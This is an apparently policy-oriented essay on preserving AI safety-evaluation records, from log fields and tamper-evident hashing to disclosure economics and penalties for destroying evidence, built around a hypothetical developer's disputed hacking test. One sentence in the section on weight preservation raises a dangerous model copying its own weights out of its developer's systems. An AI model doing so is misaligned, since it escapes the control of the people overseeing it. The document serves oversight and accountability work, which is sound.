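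### The fields of a complete record

For Calder's March hacking test, a complete record would contain the following:

| Field | What Calder should keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) that identifies them | The name "Calder 3" covers many versions |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions the model received before each task | An instruction to refuse risky requests can lower the score |
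| Surrounding software and tools | The code, the list of tools and a copy of the test machine's disk | A broken tool can look like a lack of ability |
| Sampling settings | The degree of randomness and the limits on length, time and cost | A tight limit can stop an attempt just before it succeeds |
| Test items | The text and files of all 70 tasks, with version numbers | The engineers repaired some tasks before May |
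| Transcripts | All 700, including failures | Nobody can separate refusals from real failures |
| Grader | The grading code or model, its version, its instructions and its full output | Two graders can score the same attempt differently |
| Exclusions | Each attempt left out of the score, who left it out, and why | The 54% becomes 44% without explanation |
| Number of attempts | How many Calder planned, started, finished and retried | Calder can report only its best attempts or runs |
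| Reviewers' decisions | Both reviewers' notes on the 20 disputed successes, and the figure Calder adopted | Nobody can tell that the reviewers disagreed |

Calder should keep records of the grader as carefully as records of the model. If it used another company's model to grade the attempts, that company may have withdrawn the grader by the time anyone checks the test. Calder should therefore keep the grader's reasoning on each attempt as well as the pass or fail result.

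The number of runs matters because chance alone moves a score. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 50%. If every attempt is independent, the score on 200 attempts will typically land about 3.5 percentage points above or below that. If Calder ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score, that score would average about 46%, safely under the threshold. Every file from the reported run would be genuine. (Drug makers can pass a bad batch in the same way, by retesting it.)

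### What a real log contains

The logs of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, cover most of this list. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference manual for the log format, each log holds the model's name and settings, the task version, the identifiers of the test items, the graders, and the limits on each attempt. It also records the versions of the installed software packages and the revision of the test code. Another field shows whether the code included edits that had not been committed to the project's history. If it did, the revision number does not fully identify the code that ran.

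Several fields in an Inspect log make selective counting easier to spot. The log gives the planned number of attempts and the number that finished without an error, and it lists errors that led to a retry. If someone changes a setting during a run, the log can show the old value, the new value and who changed it. If a reviewer throws out an attempt, the log stores the time and the reviewer's name, but giving a reason is optional. A retention rule should require a reason.

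The format identifies the model by name but has no standard field for a hash of the weights, so Calder would have to add one. Engineers can also switch off the detailed record of each attempt. Inspect's own editing function preserves old scores, but anyone with the right access to the log file can rewrite it with another program.

An Inspect log would not normally include the head of testing's warning to the product team or the manager's request for a new run either. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose recording such decisions in the same log as the technical events. They built a small open-source program that records training and evaluation automatically. Managers use a separate command to record an approval, an exception to a normal safeguard, or a formal statement about the model, along with their reasons.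 At Calder, the request for a new run would then appear in the log between the March and May results.

The three Brown University researchers built the program to show that the idea is feasible. They did not test whether auditors find such logs useful, or whether managers enter their real reasons. They note that an audit trail can show the order of events but not whether one event caused another.

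### Why a rerun gives different answers

Inspect can export the settings from an old log so an engineer can rerun the test. However, the model will probably behave differently, even with the same weights.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

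In practice, a model given the same prompt repeatedly often produces different text, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes asking an open model 1,000 times at that setting to write about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", with further differences later in the text.

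The cause was other people's requests. A server handles several requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one ranks first, which changes the text that follows.

Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices, doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choice of tokens, not these differences in arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the variation depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. A complete record should therefore include all three.

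The effect on a test score can be large. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs of the same tests. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found significant variation for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but almost none for tokens that were nearly certain or nearly impossible. A model's output is therefore more likely to change between runs at points where several tokens were plausible.

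Developers can remove much of this variation if they accept slower tests. When Thinking Machines Lab used software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the better version of that software increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is a "tractable engineering problem". That is convincing for a single answer, but a hacking test also depends on network delays and the responses of other programs, which can vary each time.

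### Rerunning a test and re-reading it

A rerun of Calder's March test, even one done honestly, could mislead. If the model's true success rate was 54% and the attempts were independent, a second run of 200 attempts would score below 50% about one time in nine. Calder could then present that result as proof that the model had never crossed the threshold.

The transcripts are much better evidence of what happened in March. A third reviewer could read the 12 transcripts that the first two reviewers disagree on and check the order of events, much as Liu used stored files to correct the agent rankings.

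But transcripts show only what the model did under the conditions of the original test. To find out whether better tools would have raised the score, or whether the model has a dangerous ability that nobody tested for in March, an investigator has to run the model again, which requires its weights.

### Keeping retired models

Developers regularly withdraw old models from public use because each one they keep running takes up expensive computers. They can do this without deleting the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. It called the promise a "small and low-cost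 first step".

When Anthropic committed to preserving model weights, the blogger thezvi thought the commitment went beyond anything other AI labs had done (*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*). Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3 became the first model to go through the company's full retirement process in January 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* says that Anthropic normally ends public access to a retired model but keeps its weights. The company made an exception for Opus 3 and left it available to paying users.

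The promise would be of limited use for checking safety tests. Calder never released the version it tested in March and did not use it for internal work, so the same promise from Calder would not cover it. The promise would also end if the company closed, which is when records are at particular risk, as the loss of the Theranos database showed. And it gives no outsider the right to run the model.

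*On model weight preservation* warns that if a model is so dangerous that its developer has to shut it down in an emergency, keeping its weights could be reckless, because a thief might steal them or the model itself might copy them out of the developer's systems.

### What storage costs

The following estimates assume that ordinary cloud storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month and archive storage, where data can take hours to retrieve, costs $0.001. They also assume that prices stay the same for ten years.

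A transcript of 10,000 words takes about 60 kilobytes as plain text. Allowing one megabyte per transcript leaves room for tool output, scores and settings, so a million transcripts would need about one terabyte. Ordinary storage for that much data would cost $20 a month.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For a model with one trillion weights stored at two bytes each, one checkpoint would take up two terabytes.

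| What the developer keeps | Size | Ordinary storage for ten years | Archive storage for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million transcripts | 1 TB | $2,400 | $120 |
| One trillion-parameter checkpoint | 2 TB | $4,800 | $240 |
| 100 such checkpoints | 200 TB | $480,000 | $24,000 |

Storing the transcripts costs far less than producing them. If each attempt cost just $1 to run, the million attempts would have cost $1 million, about 400 times as much as ten years of ordinary storage.

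Careless logging can still make the files far larger. When a model works through a task in many steps, the software usually sends it the whole conversation again at each step. If an attempt has 100 steps and each adds 10 kilobytes, the finished conversation takes up one megabyte, but a log that saves every full request takes up about 50 megabytes. For a million attempts, that would raise the ten-year cost from $2,400 to about $120,000. The UK AI Security Institute says that newer versions of Inspect avoid this by storing repeated messages only once, which saves the most space on long tasks.

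These figures leave out backups, staff time and security. For weights, security probably costs the most, since a stolen checkpoint could be worth far more than $4,800 to a thief. Running an old trillion-parameter model would also require many specialised chips and software that still worked with it. Cost is therefore a stronger reason for deleting the weights of minor test versions than for deleting transcripts, where it is a poor excuse.

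### Making changes visible

An employee can edit a stored file. Developers can make such edits detectable with a tamper-evident log, which relies on a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code under a modern function such as SHA-256.

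In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_(i-1) is the previous code, H is the hash function and h_i is the new code. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose Calder logs three entries in March, and someone later changes the number of successes from 108 to 88. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

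| Entry | Original record | Original code | Altered record | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test started, 200 attempts planned | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | 108 successes | a94b | 88 successes | 5f20 |
| 3 | Reviewers dispute 20 successes | 03d8 | Unchanged | e6b7 |

If the forger changes only the record, anyone who recalculates the codes will find that entry 2 should now have the code 5f20, not a94b. The checking tool that Ojewale and colleagues built recalculates the codes and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

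A cleverer forger would recalculate the codes for entries 2 and 3 as well. The altered log would then be consistent, and a checker who had only that file would find nothing wrong. The forger could also delete entry 3, because a shorter chain is still valid. But if Calder had sent the code 03d8 to someone outside the company in March, that person could see that the log no longer ended in that code. The guarantee in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), a design for logging AI systems, likewise holds only if the organisation exports the codes and someone preserves them.

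The outsider could be a regulator or a timestamping service, a company that signs the code together with the date and time. Neither has to see the test results, and the code does not reveal them unless the record is easy to guess. If a record contains only a percentage, for example, an outsider could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this.

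### Proving that one transcript is genuine

A regulator who wants to check only a few files out of a million against a hash chain needs every record to recalculate it. A Merkle tree removes that need. The developer hashes each transcript, joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one code remains. This code, called the root, depends on every transcript.

With four transcripts, A, B, C and D, the developer combines the codes of A and B, then those of C and D, and then combines the two results to get the root. To prove that C was in the set, it hands over C, the code of D and the combined code of A and B. The regulator can calculate the root from these without seeing A, B or D, and compare it with the one she received in March.

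The number of codes in the proof grows slowly as documents are added. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses the method to record training data, gives the number as log2 n for n documents. For a million transcripts, that is about 20 codes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, cites earlier work in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was 3 kilobytes.

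A regulator could use this to enforce the promise in METR's template to supply a larger random sample of inputs and outputs on request. Calder would deposit the root and the number of transcripts on the day of the test. Two years later the regulator would pick 50 numbers at random and ask for those transcripts. If Calder had deleted or altered 5% of the files, the regulator would have a 92% chance of picking at least one of them.

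Red-teaming needs a slightly different design because testers often return to an earlier point in a conversation and try another approach, so one conversation can have several endings. An ordinary chain records only one line of history, so a second ending would look like tampering. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying chatbot conversations, gives each branch its own chain and combines the final codes in a Merkle tree.

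None of this proves that the developer tested the model it named. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a way to prove which model was used when AI systems assess grant applications. The model runs inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement identifying the model, the instructions and the scoring guide. A timestamp establishes the date, and a tamper-evident log stores the full record. An AI developer could use the same method for safety evaluations, but an outsider would have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

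Who keeps the log also matters. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps expose false website certificates, uses Merkle trees on a very large scale. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) found in a formal analysis that a dishonest log keeper can break the system's guarantee that the certificates browsers accept will appear in the logs. With an honest keeper, the guarantee holds only after a set delay for adding new entries. An AI retention law should therefore set a short deadline for depositing codes and not let Calder keep the only copy.

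### The test that nobody logged

A tamper-evident log protects only what someone puts in it. If Calder had run the March test without logging it, every code would match and the log would look complete.

Nobody knows how often developers leave safety tests out of their reports, because researchers can count the details missing from published reports but not the reports that were never written. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists selective reporting among the threats to such trials, and gives the hypothetical example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the one with a positive result.

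The published reports already have large gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the reporting standard of McCaslin and colleagues. It found that developers reported many details inconsistently, and that their reporting was weakest on sample test questions and the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities.

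*Evaluation Cards* covers far more tests, with about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed for a rerun was missing in 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. For the 180 combinations of model and test that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' reports gave an average of 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders' reports gave 16.6%. Most of these tests were general benchmarks. A developer may also keep details that it does not publish, so the figures do not show that the records are gone.

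A run register, which lists every test started, would help reveal missing tests. Before the results of a test were known, Calder would enter its number, the date, a hash of the weights, a hash of the test plan and the planned number of attempts, and send the entry to an outside body. When the test ended, Calder would add the result or explain why the test had stopped early. An investigator who saw test 31 in March and test 38 in May could then ask for the records of both and of the six tests in between.

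AI developers seldom do anything like this in public. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a plan registered in advance, but the field was empty for all 635 of its benchmarks.

Calder could still avoid the register by running a test secretly and registering a second attempt only if it liked the result. A law could make this harder in three ways:

- **Access to the weights.** Calder's systems could refuse to load a model for testing without a register number, and keep a log of every time someone loaded it.
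- **Computing records.** An auditor could compare the register with bills for computing time. This would probably expose an unregistered test with 700 long attempts, but not a quick trial of ten.
- **A fixed schedule.** The November 2025 version of METR's template promises at least light testing at set points, such as each doubling of effective computing power and after each later phase of training. If Calder made the same promise, an outsider would know when to expect an entry and could ask why there was none.

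*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes attaching devices to AI chips. These devices could prove that a developer had run particular automated tests at regular intervals during training, without revealing the model. Researchers have built prototypes of some of the privacy features. Even a finished system would not detect an extra test run on chips that lack the device.

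### Which records to keep, and for how long

Developers do not need to treat a list of test dates and a two-terabyte checkpoint in the same way. A law could divide the records into four tiers, according to their size and their value to an investigator:

| Tier | Records | Typical size | How long to keep them | What goes outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run register, test plans, scores, exclusions, reviewers' notes and release decisions | Megabytes per test | Ten years after the model's last use | Register entries before each test; a copy of the rest soon after |
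| 2 | Transcripts, test items, grader output, code and copies of the test machine | Gigabytes per test | Ten years after the test | A Merkle root on the day the test ends |
| 3 | Weights of released models, and of test versions that came close to a danger threshold | Terabytes per version | As long as the model is in use, plus five years | A hash of the weights |
| 4 | Duplicate requests and temporary files | Up to about 50 times the size of the transcripts | 90 days | Nothing |

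The first two tiers should cover every safety evaluation, whatever the result, so that nobody at Calder has to decide which results are adverse. Together, these tiers would preserve nearly everything needed to re-examine the March test. Transcripts that contain working instructions for an attack would need tighter security, so only their root leaves the company.

The third tier can't cover every version, because a developer may test hundreds of them. A reasonable rule would require developers to keep any version that scored above a threshold or less than five percentage points below it. The rule should use the first automatic score, before anyone excludes an attempt. Calder would then have to keep the March weights, because their first automatic score was 54%. If it could use the first reviewer's 44% instead, it could delete them.

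## Would a duty to keep bad results discourage testing?

A retention duty would probably discourage some testing if the law did nothing else, because a developer that never runs a test has no bad result to keep. At present, Calder can run a hacking test, learn from it, repair the model and delete the transcripts. Under a ten-year retention duty, an injured user or a state attorney general could later use those transcripts against Calder. Its lawyers might then advise it to run fewer tests, choose easier ones and keep its worries out of writing. If Calder followed that advice, it would find and repair fewer problems, and there would be fewer records of them.

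A duty to keep bad results could plausibly discourage testing. Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins it had found in its old transcripts, and within months the FTC was demanding its safety documents. No public evidence shows that Anthropic tests less as a result, but other developers' lawyers have probably noticed that the demand followed the disclosure.

### What customers infer from silence

Economists have long studied the related question of whether the law has to force sellers to reveal bad news about their products. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that customers can often get sellers to reveal it without a law. He imagined a seller of closed boxes that hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie. If a label promises "at least six", customers should assume exactly six,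 because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even if it is low.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can hide data but not falsify it. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, he assumes the worst, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

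Both arguments assume that customers know the seller has the information, but Calder's customers don't know whether it ran a test in March. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models that uncertainty. Some firms in the model are silent because they found something bad, and others because they never looked. Customers can't tell them apart, so they trust every silent firm less, but they still trust the worst ones more than they should.

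That makes testing more attractive when disclosure is voluntary. Let h be the harm a product is expected to do, π(h) the firm's profit when customers know h, and h* the harm that customers assume when a firm is silent. Leaving aside the cost of the test, learning h is worth this much to the firm:

Mandatory disclosure: E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

Voluntary disclosure: E[max(π(h) − π(h*), 0)]

A firm deciding whether to test counts a bad result as a loss if it must disclose it, but as zero if it can bury it. More firms therefore test when disclosure is voluntary, and more good news reaches customers, who would otherwise avoid some safe products. Polinsky and Shavell show that this gain can be larger or smaller than the harm from hidden bad news. They also show that when the demand curve is a straight line, a firm that must disclose captures only half of what its information is worth to society, so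 it would test too little even if nobody ever sued.

Other models are more favorable to disclosure duties. In Shavell (1994), *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, sellers who may stay silent spend too much on gathering information, and mandatory disclosure is the better rule for them. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome if owners know more than buyers before they investigate. Frontier developers usually have that advantage, so the theory doesn't settle whether a duty to keep bad results would discourage testing.

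It also concerns a duty to publish results, which is more demanding than a duty to keep them. A duty to keep results discourages testing less, to the extent that a result may stay in the files for ten years without anyone asking for it.

### Calder decides whether to test

An example with invented numbers shows what the objection depends on. Calder can run a $1 million test that is always accurate. Its AI model has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case Calder publishes the result and gains $3 million in sales, and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Repairing a dangerous model costs Calder $8 million, net of any extra sales. Releasing it unrepaired does $100 million of harm to other people.

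If Calder can delete a bad result, it is no worse off than if it had never tested. If it has to keep the result and releases the model without fixing it, the record adds $10 million to its expected legal costs. If the law also requires the test, Calder faces an expected $5 million in penalties for skipping it.

| | No duties | Duty to keep | Duties to test and to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's gain from testing | $1.4 million | −$0.2 million | −$0.2 million |
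| Calder's gain from not testing | $0 | $0 | −$5 million |
| What Calder does | Tests, deletes a bad result and releases the model anyway | Doesn't test | Tests, and repairs a dangerous model |
| Expected harm to others | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |

With no duties, testing costs Calder $1 million and has an 80% chance of bringing in $3 million, for an expected gain of $1.4 million. With a duty to keep the result, Calder would rather pay $8 million for a repair than $10 million in legal costs, so testing also carries a 20% chance of spending $8 million. This adds an expected cost of $1.6 million, which turns the gain into an expected loss of $200,000, so Calder would not test.

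The retention duty stops Calder from testing here, but it does not make the public less safe, because Calder would have deleted and ignored a bad result. Customers lose only the chance to learn of a good one. Calder would still test under the duty if customers' distrust of an untested model cost it more than $200,000 in sales.

The objection is much more serious if Calder would have acted on the bad result. Suppose a repair leaves Calder $1 million better off, perhaps because it avoids a scandal. With no duties, Calder tests, repairs a dangerous model and deletes the file, and the repaired model hurts nobody. If Calder must keep the file, people harmed by earlier versions can use it, which adds $10 million to Calder's legal costs even after the repair. Testing then goes from an expected gain of $1.6 million to an expected loss of $400,000, so Calder stops testing, and expected harm rises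 from zero to $20 million.

So a retention duty is most likely to discourage testing by a developer that fixes the problems it finds but would be punished for the record anyway. In this example, Calder keeps testing as long as the old record adds less than $8 million to its legal costs.

### Wagner's case against rewarding ignorance

Wendy Wagner, a US law professor, argued that courts already reward companies for not testing, with or without a retention duty. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997), she examined lawsuits over chemicals that cause cancer and other diseases long after exposure. The victim must produce scientific research linking the product to the illness. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the victim's claim usually fails. She called this "immunity for ignorance". She also described a "penalty for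 knowledge", because a company that tests voluntarily may produce the evidence its opponents need.

Good testing doesn't reliably protect a manufacturer from liability. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose research was as thorough as current science allowed, but others don't, and the plaintiff often chooses where to sue. A jury may also decide that the research fell slightly short. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed the liability rules.

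Other evidence fits her account. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reported in 2005 that chemical companies did not have to test a new chemical before submitting it for government review unless a specific rule required it, and that they generally didn't. The objection predicts this, but toxicity tests are expensive, and many companies would have skipped them even without fear of lawsuits.

Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. Most harms from AI are easier to trace. If a user poisons herself by following advice from Calder's chatbot, the conversation shows what the chatbot told her, and she can sue without Calder's red-teaming records. So Calder gains less from not knowing about its product's risks than a company that makes solvents does. Wagner's argument applies better to a biological attack, where nobody may be able to say how much a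 model helped, or to slow psychological harm among millions of users.

### The EPA's amnesty for old studies

By 1990, EPA suspected that many companies had wrongly dismissed studies they should have reported as evidence of substantial risks. The companies replied that EPA's very high penalties discouraged them from searching their own files.

In February 1991 EPA offered a one-time amnesty, described in its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991). A company that signed up would audit its files and pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other unreported study, up to a total of $1 million. The cap mattered most to companies with the most unreported studies, because after 167 of the $6,000 studies a company paid nothing more. EPA also warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not sign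 up.

About 125 companies registered and submitted "thousands of studies", according to *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* reports 123 settlements by 1996. It also reports 25,222 initial notices of substantial risk from 1977 to December 2025, but that total includes both amnesty submissions and ordinary reports.

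These studies count against the simplest version of the objection. A reporting duty had been in force since 1977, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day, yet companies still ran thousands of tests whose results they eventually had to report, and they kept the files. However, many companies may have believed that the studies were not reportable, and nobody can count the studies that companies decided not to run.

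Despite the amnesty, DuPont's PFOA findings stayed hidden from EPA for another decade. The amnesty also covered only the government's claims over late reporting, not claims by people the chemicals had injured.

### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

EPA later made leniency permanent. Under its audit policy, adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

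The companies that use such a policy may not be the ones with the most serious violations. The economists Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the EPA had found by its usual methods. They concluded in 2004 that the self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than pollution.

EPA has also agreed to cap the liability of individual companies. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, Hewlett-Packard agreed to audit its facilities with its total liability for what it found capped at $600,000. It paid the full amount, so the cap probably saved it money.

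Many states went further and let companies keep their environmental audits confidential. In a 1998 review of ten states, GAO found that nine had a programme offering confidentiality, reduced penalties or both. EPA opposed confidentiality because, unlike a reduced penalty, it hides evidence from regulators and the public.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

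The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976, was meant to spread such warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may still find that he broke a rule, but it normally won't fine him or suspend his licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots with a recent violation on their record. The system has received about two million reports.

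That is good evidence that people report more when they have less to fear, but weaker evidence about how companies behave. The scheme protects an individual's licence, and the airline still has to preserve its recordings and documents after an accident. AI engineers don't have licences to lose, so an engineer at Calder who wants to report a hidden test result is more likely to fear being fired. Protection from retaliation would therefore help her more than immunity from a regulator.

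### The privilege most courts refused

American companies have also asked judges to keep their internal safety reviews out of lawsuits under the self-critical analysis privilege. This privilege goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a malpractice case in Washington, D.C. The judge refused to make the hospital hand over minutes of meetings where its doctors reviewed their own work, because he thought they would stop criticising one another if patients' lawyers could read what they said.

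Some trial judges extended this reasoning to other fields, but federal appeals courts have mostly been unwilling to adopt it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of safety meetings held on his ship before his accident. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ordered the company to produce them. The court said companies have many other reasons to review safety, above all to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

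The Ninth Circuit and the judge in *Bredice* were both guessing about behaviour. Companies have continued to hold safety reviews in the decades since, which supports the Ninth Circuit's guess, but nobody knows how frank those reviews would have been under a privilege. Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Calder can't expect a federal court in California to protect the March transcripts merely because they came from an honest attempt to find faults.

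### Requiring the test as well

The most direct answer to the objection is to require testing. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require firms to disclose what they learn. They doubt that it can, because regulators know too little. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for resistance to flames but not for toxic smoke.

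An AI rule would have the same gaps. A regulator could require a hacking test before release, and Calder could run an easy one with poor tools and few attempts. A retention duty would help, because the transcripts would show how hard Calder had tried. Europe's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, so a European developer can't lawfully respond to a retention duty by stopping its tests. California and New York require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which gives weaker protection against this.

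Courts could also hold companies liable for failing to test. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, a law review article, proposes treating a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance even if nobody can prove an injury. California is already suing OpenAI for public nuisance, but over failures in the company's safeguards rather than a failure to test.

A list of required tests cannot include tests that nobody has thought of yet. Red-teamers often find problems by following a hunch, and a developer worried about having to keep bad results can quietly give them less time to do so.

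### Limiting what courts can do with a result

A full privilege would protect those exploratory tests but defeat much of the purpose of keeping their records. The user whom Calder's chatbot poisoned would know that the January transcripts existed but could not use them.

A narrower rule would protect developers that act on what they find. If Calder recorded a bad result, reported it to a regulator and repaired the fault before releasing the model, an injured person could not use that result to prove that Calder was at fault, though the regulator could still read it. The protection would end if Calder released the model unrepaired or cited its testing in its defence. Under a similar rule in federal evidence law, a plaintiff generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence.

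In the numerical model, this would help Calder if it repairs its models, since the old file would no longer add $10 million to its legal costs, but not if it releases a dangerous model anyway. The January red-teaming would not be protected, because Calder knew about the dangerous doses and left the chatbot on sale. The March hacking test might be, if a court accepted that training the model to refuse hacking requests was a real repair. That would be hard to argue if any competent criminal could get past the refusals.

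### Reducing penalties for prompt reports

Lower fines for prompt reporting would be easier to introduce, but they only work if the full fine is worth avoiding. The EPA could offer an amnesty because companies already faced large penalties. No main US law on frontier AI clearly fines a developer for deleting an unpublished result, so an amnesty would offer developers little. Larger penalties might not increase disclosure either. In the model from Dye (2017), *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, sellers disclose less often as the damages for withholding information rise.

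A workable version for AI might reduce the fine for any related violation if the developer reported an adverse result and its planned repair within 30 days. It should exclude results the regulator had already requested. Like the EPA's amnesty, it would not affect private lawsuits, so it would also need the narrower evidence rule.

### What people stop writing down

Even with all three remedies, a duty to keep bad results could still discourage staff from writing candidly about them. It is less likely to discourage testing, because frontier developers need to test their models to improve and sell them, and giving that up would be expensive. Their software also records the tests automatically. But a developer could easily tell staff to discuss a bad result by telephone, and a regulator would have trouble noticing.

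A law can require Calder to record each excluded attempt, any disagreement between reviewers and the reasons for a release. Leaving out the reasons would break the rule, whatever Calder's motive. But the law can't make the head of testing write, "I think this model is dangerous," when she knows that a jury may read it. Some of those warnings will no longer be written, and they are often the best evidence of what a company knew. The law would still preserve the scores and transcripts, which Calder can delete at present.

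## What penalties would deter destruction?

A fine deters a developer from destroying a record only if the developer expects destruction to cost more than keeping the record. When a record could decide a $2 billion lawsuit, the fine may have to be around $2 billion, because a lot of destruction probably goes unnoticed. State AI laws in the US cap fines at a tiny fraction of that. Making destruction easier to detect would deter more of it than any increase in fines a legislature is likely to pass.

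### When destruction pays

Suppose criminals use Calder 3 to attack several hospitals, and Calder expects the hospitals to sue it for $2 billion. If Calder keeps the transcripts of its March hacking test, it has a 60% chance of losing, which is an expected loss of $1.2 billion. If Calder destroys them and nobody finds out, the chance falls to 20% and the expected loss to $400 million. Destroying them undetected would therefore reduce Calder's expected loss by $800 million.

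Let G be that gain, q the chance that someone detects the destruction, and s the fine. If the fine is the only consequence, destruction pays when:

G > q × s

With a 30% chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $800 million ÷ 0.3, or about $2.67 billion.

Sanchirico (2004), in *Evidence Tampering*, worked out a version in which detection also repairs the damage to the lawsuit. He imagined a manufacturer deciding whether to destroy its product tests. If the court finds out, the manufacturer's chance of losing returns to its original level, for example because the judge allows an adverse inference. The manufacturer then keeps the gain only if nobody catches it, so destruction pays when:

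(1 − q) × G > q × s

For Calder, the fine now has to exceed 0.7 × $800 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.87 billion.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed without an adverse inference | Fine needed if an inference restores the 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 30% | $2.67 billion | $1.87 billion |
| 60% | $1.33 billion | $530 million |
| 90% | $890 million | $89 million |

The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and prison, and many managers would refuse to destroy evidence however much they stood to gain. It also depends heavily on the 30%, which is a guess. The nearest estimate is for fraud. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, with a likely range of 24% to 45%. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients faced much closer scrutiny from new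 auditors, journalists and investors. The paper based its estimate on how much past fraud came to light at those companies compared with others.

Even that is an upper limit, because the extra scrutiny may have missed some frauds. A missing AI test may be harder to notice than a fraud.

### A $1 million cap and 3% of turnover

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps fines at $1 million per violation. If the deletion broke Calder's published safety framework, the state could fine it. With a 30% chance of detection and an adverse inference, a $1 million fine deters Calder from destroying records only if it would gain less than about $430,000 by doing so. Destroying the records that matter in a large lawsuit is worth far more. According to the California Assembly, the bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, which would have raised the $430,000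 threshold only to $4.3 million.

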